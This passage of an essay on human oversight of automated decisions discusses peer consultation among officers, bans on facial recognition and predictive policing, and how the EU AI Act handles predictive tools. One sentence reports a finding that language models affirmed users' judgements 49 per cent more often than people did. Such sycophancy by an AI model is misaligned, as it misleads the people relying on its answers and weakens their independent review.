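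In the opinion article *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026), Isabella Banks argues that the quality of oversight depends on how people work with one another. Professionals develop their judgement partly by consulting colleagues, and a confident score or fluent answer from a system may discourage them from asking. She also wants them to work with the system's developers and the people their decisions affect.

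The benefits office could hold a half-hour meeting each day for officers to compare the errors they had caught, which would take about four seconds per claim. If they did this before the payments stopped, they might notice that each had caught a couple of errors involving the same employer. They could then put on hold all 80 suspensions that the employer's misread records had caused in the earlier example.

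But a legislature that requires officers to meet cannot require them to speak frankly, and the Polish clerks might not have dared to. A court would also struggle to decide whether an office's working relationships were good enough to make a suspension lawful. Banks's idea is therefore more useful to someone running an office than to someone drafting a statute. Some of her evidence is also indirect. She cites a finding that leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, but this may not apply to a model that produces only a risk score.

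Green would ban some uses outright, however good the human review is, and gives police facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. A perfect reviewer could remove every false match from a surveillance system, but people would still be under surveillance, and better review might even make the system harder to oppose.

A ban is comparatively easy to enforce, because a court has to establish only that an agency used the system, not what an officer was thinking. But everyone loses whatever good the system might have done. The best objection to a ban is that it does nothing to improve whatever practice replaces the system. If a legislature prohibited fraud scores, a benefits office might go back to anonymous tips and officers' hunches, which can be just as unfair and leave fewer records.

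Legislators also tend to add a human role rather than ban a system. Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations called for a set of bans. According to Green, the 2021 proposal allowed most of the uses they had listed and classed them as high-risk instead. The final Act prohibits AI systems that predict, based *solely* on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, but not systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A police force that wants to keep a predictive tool therefore has a reason to say that an officer makes the assessment, and a court would again have to find out what that officer does.
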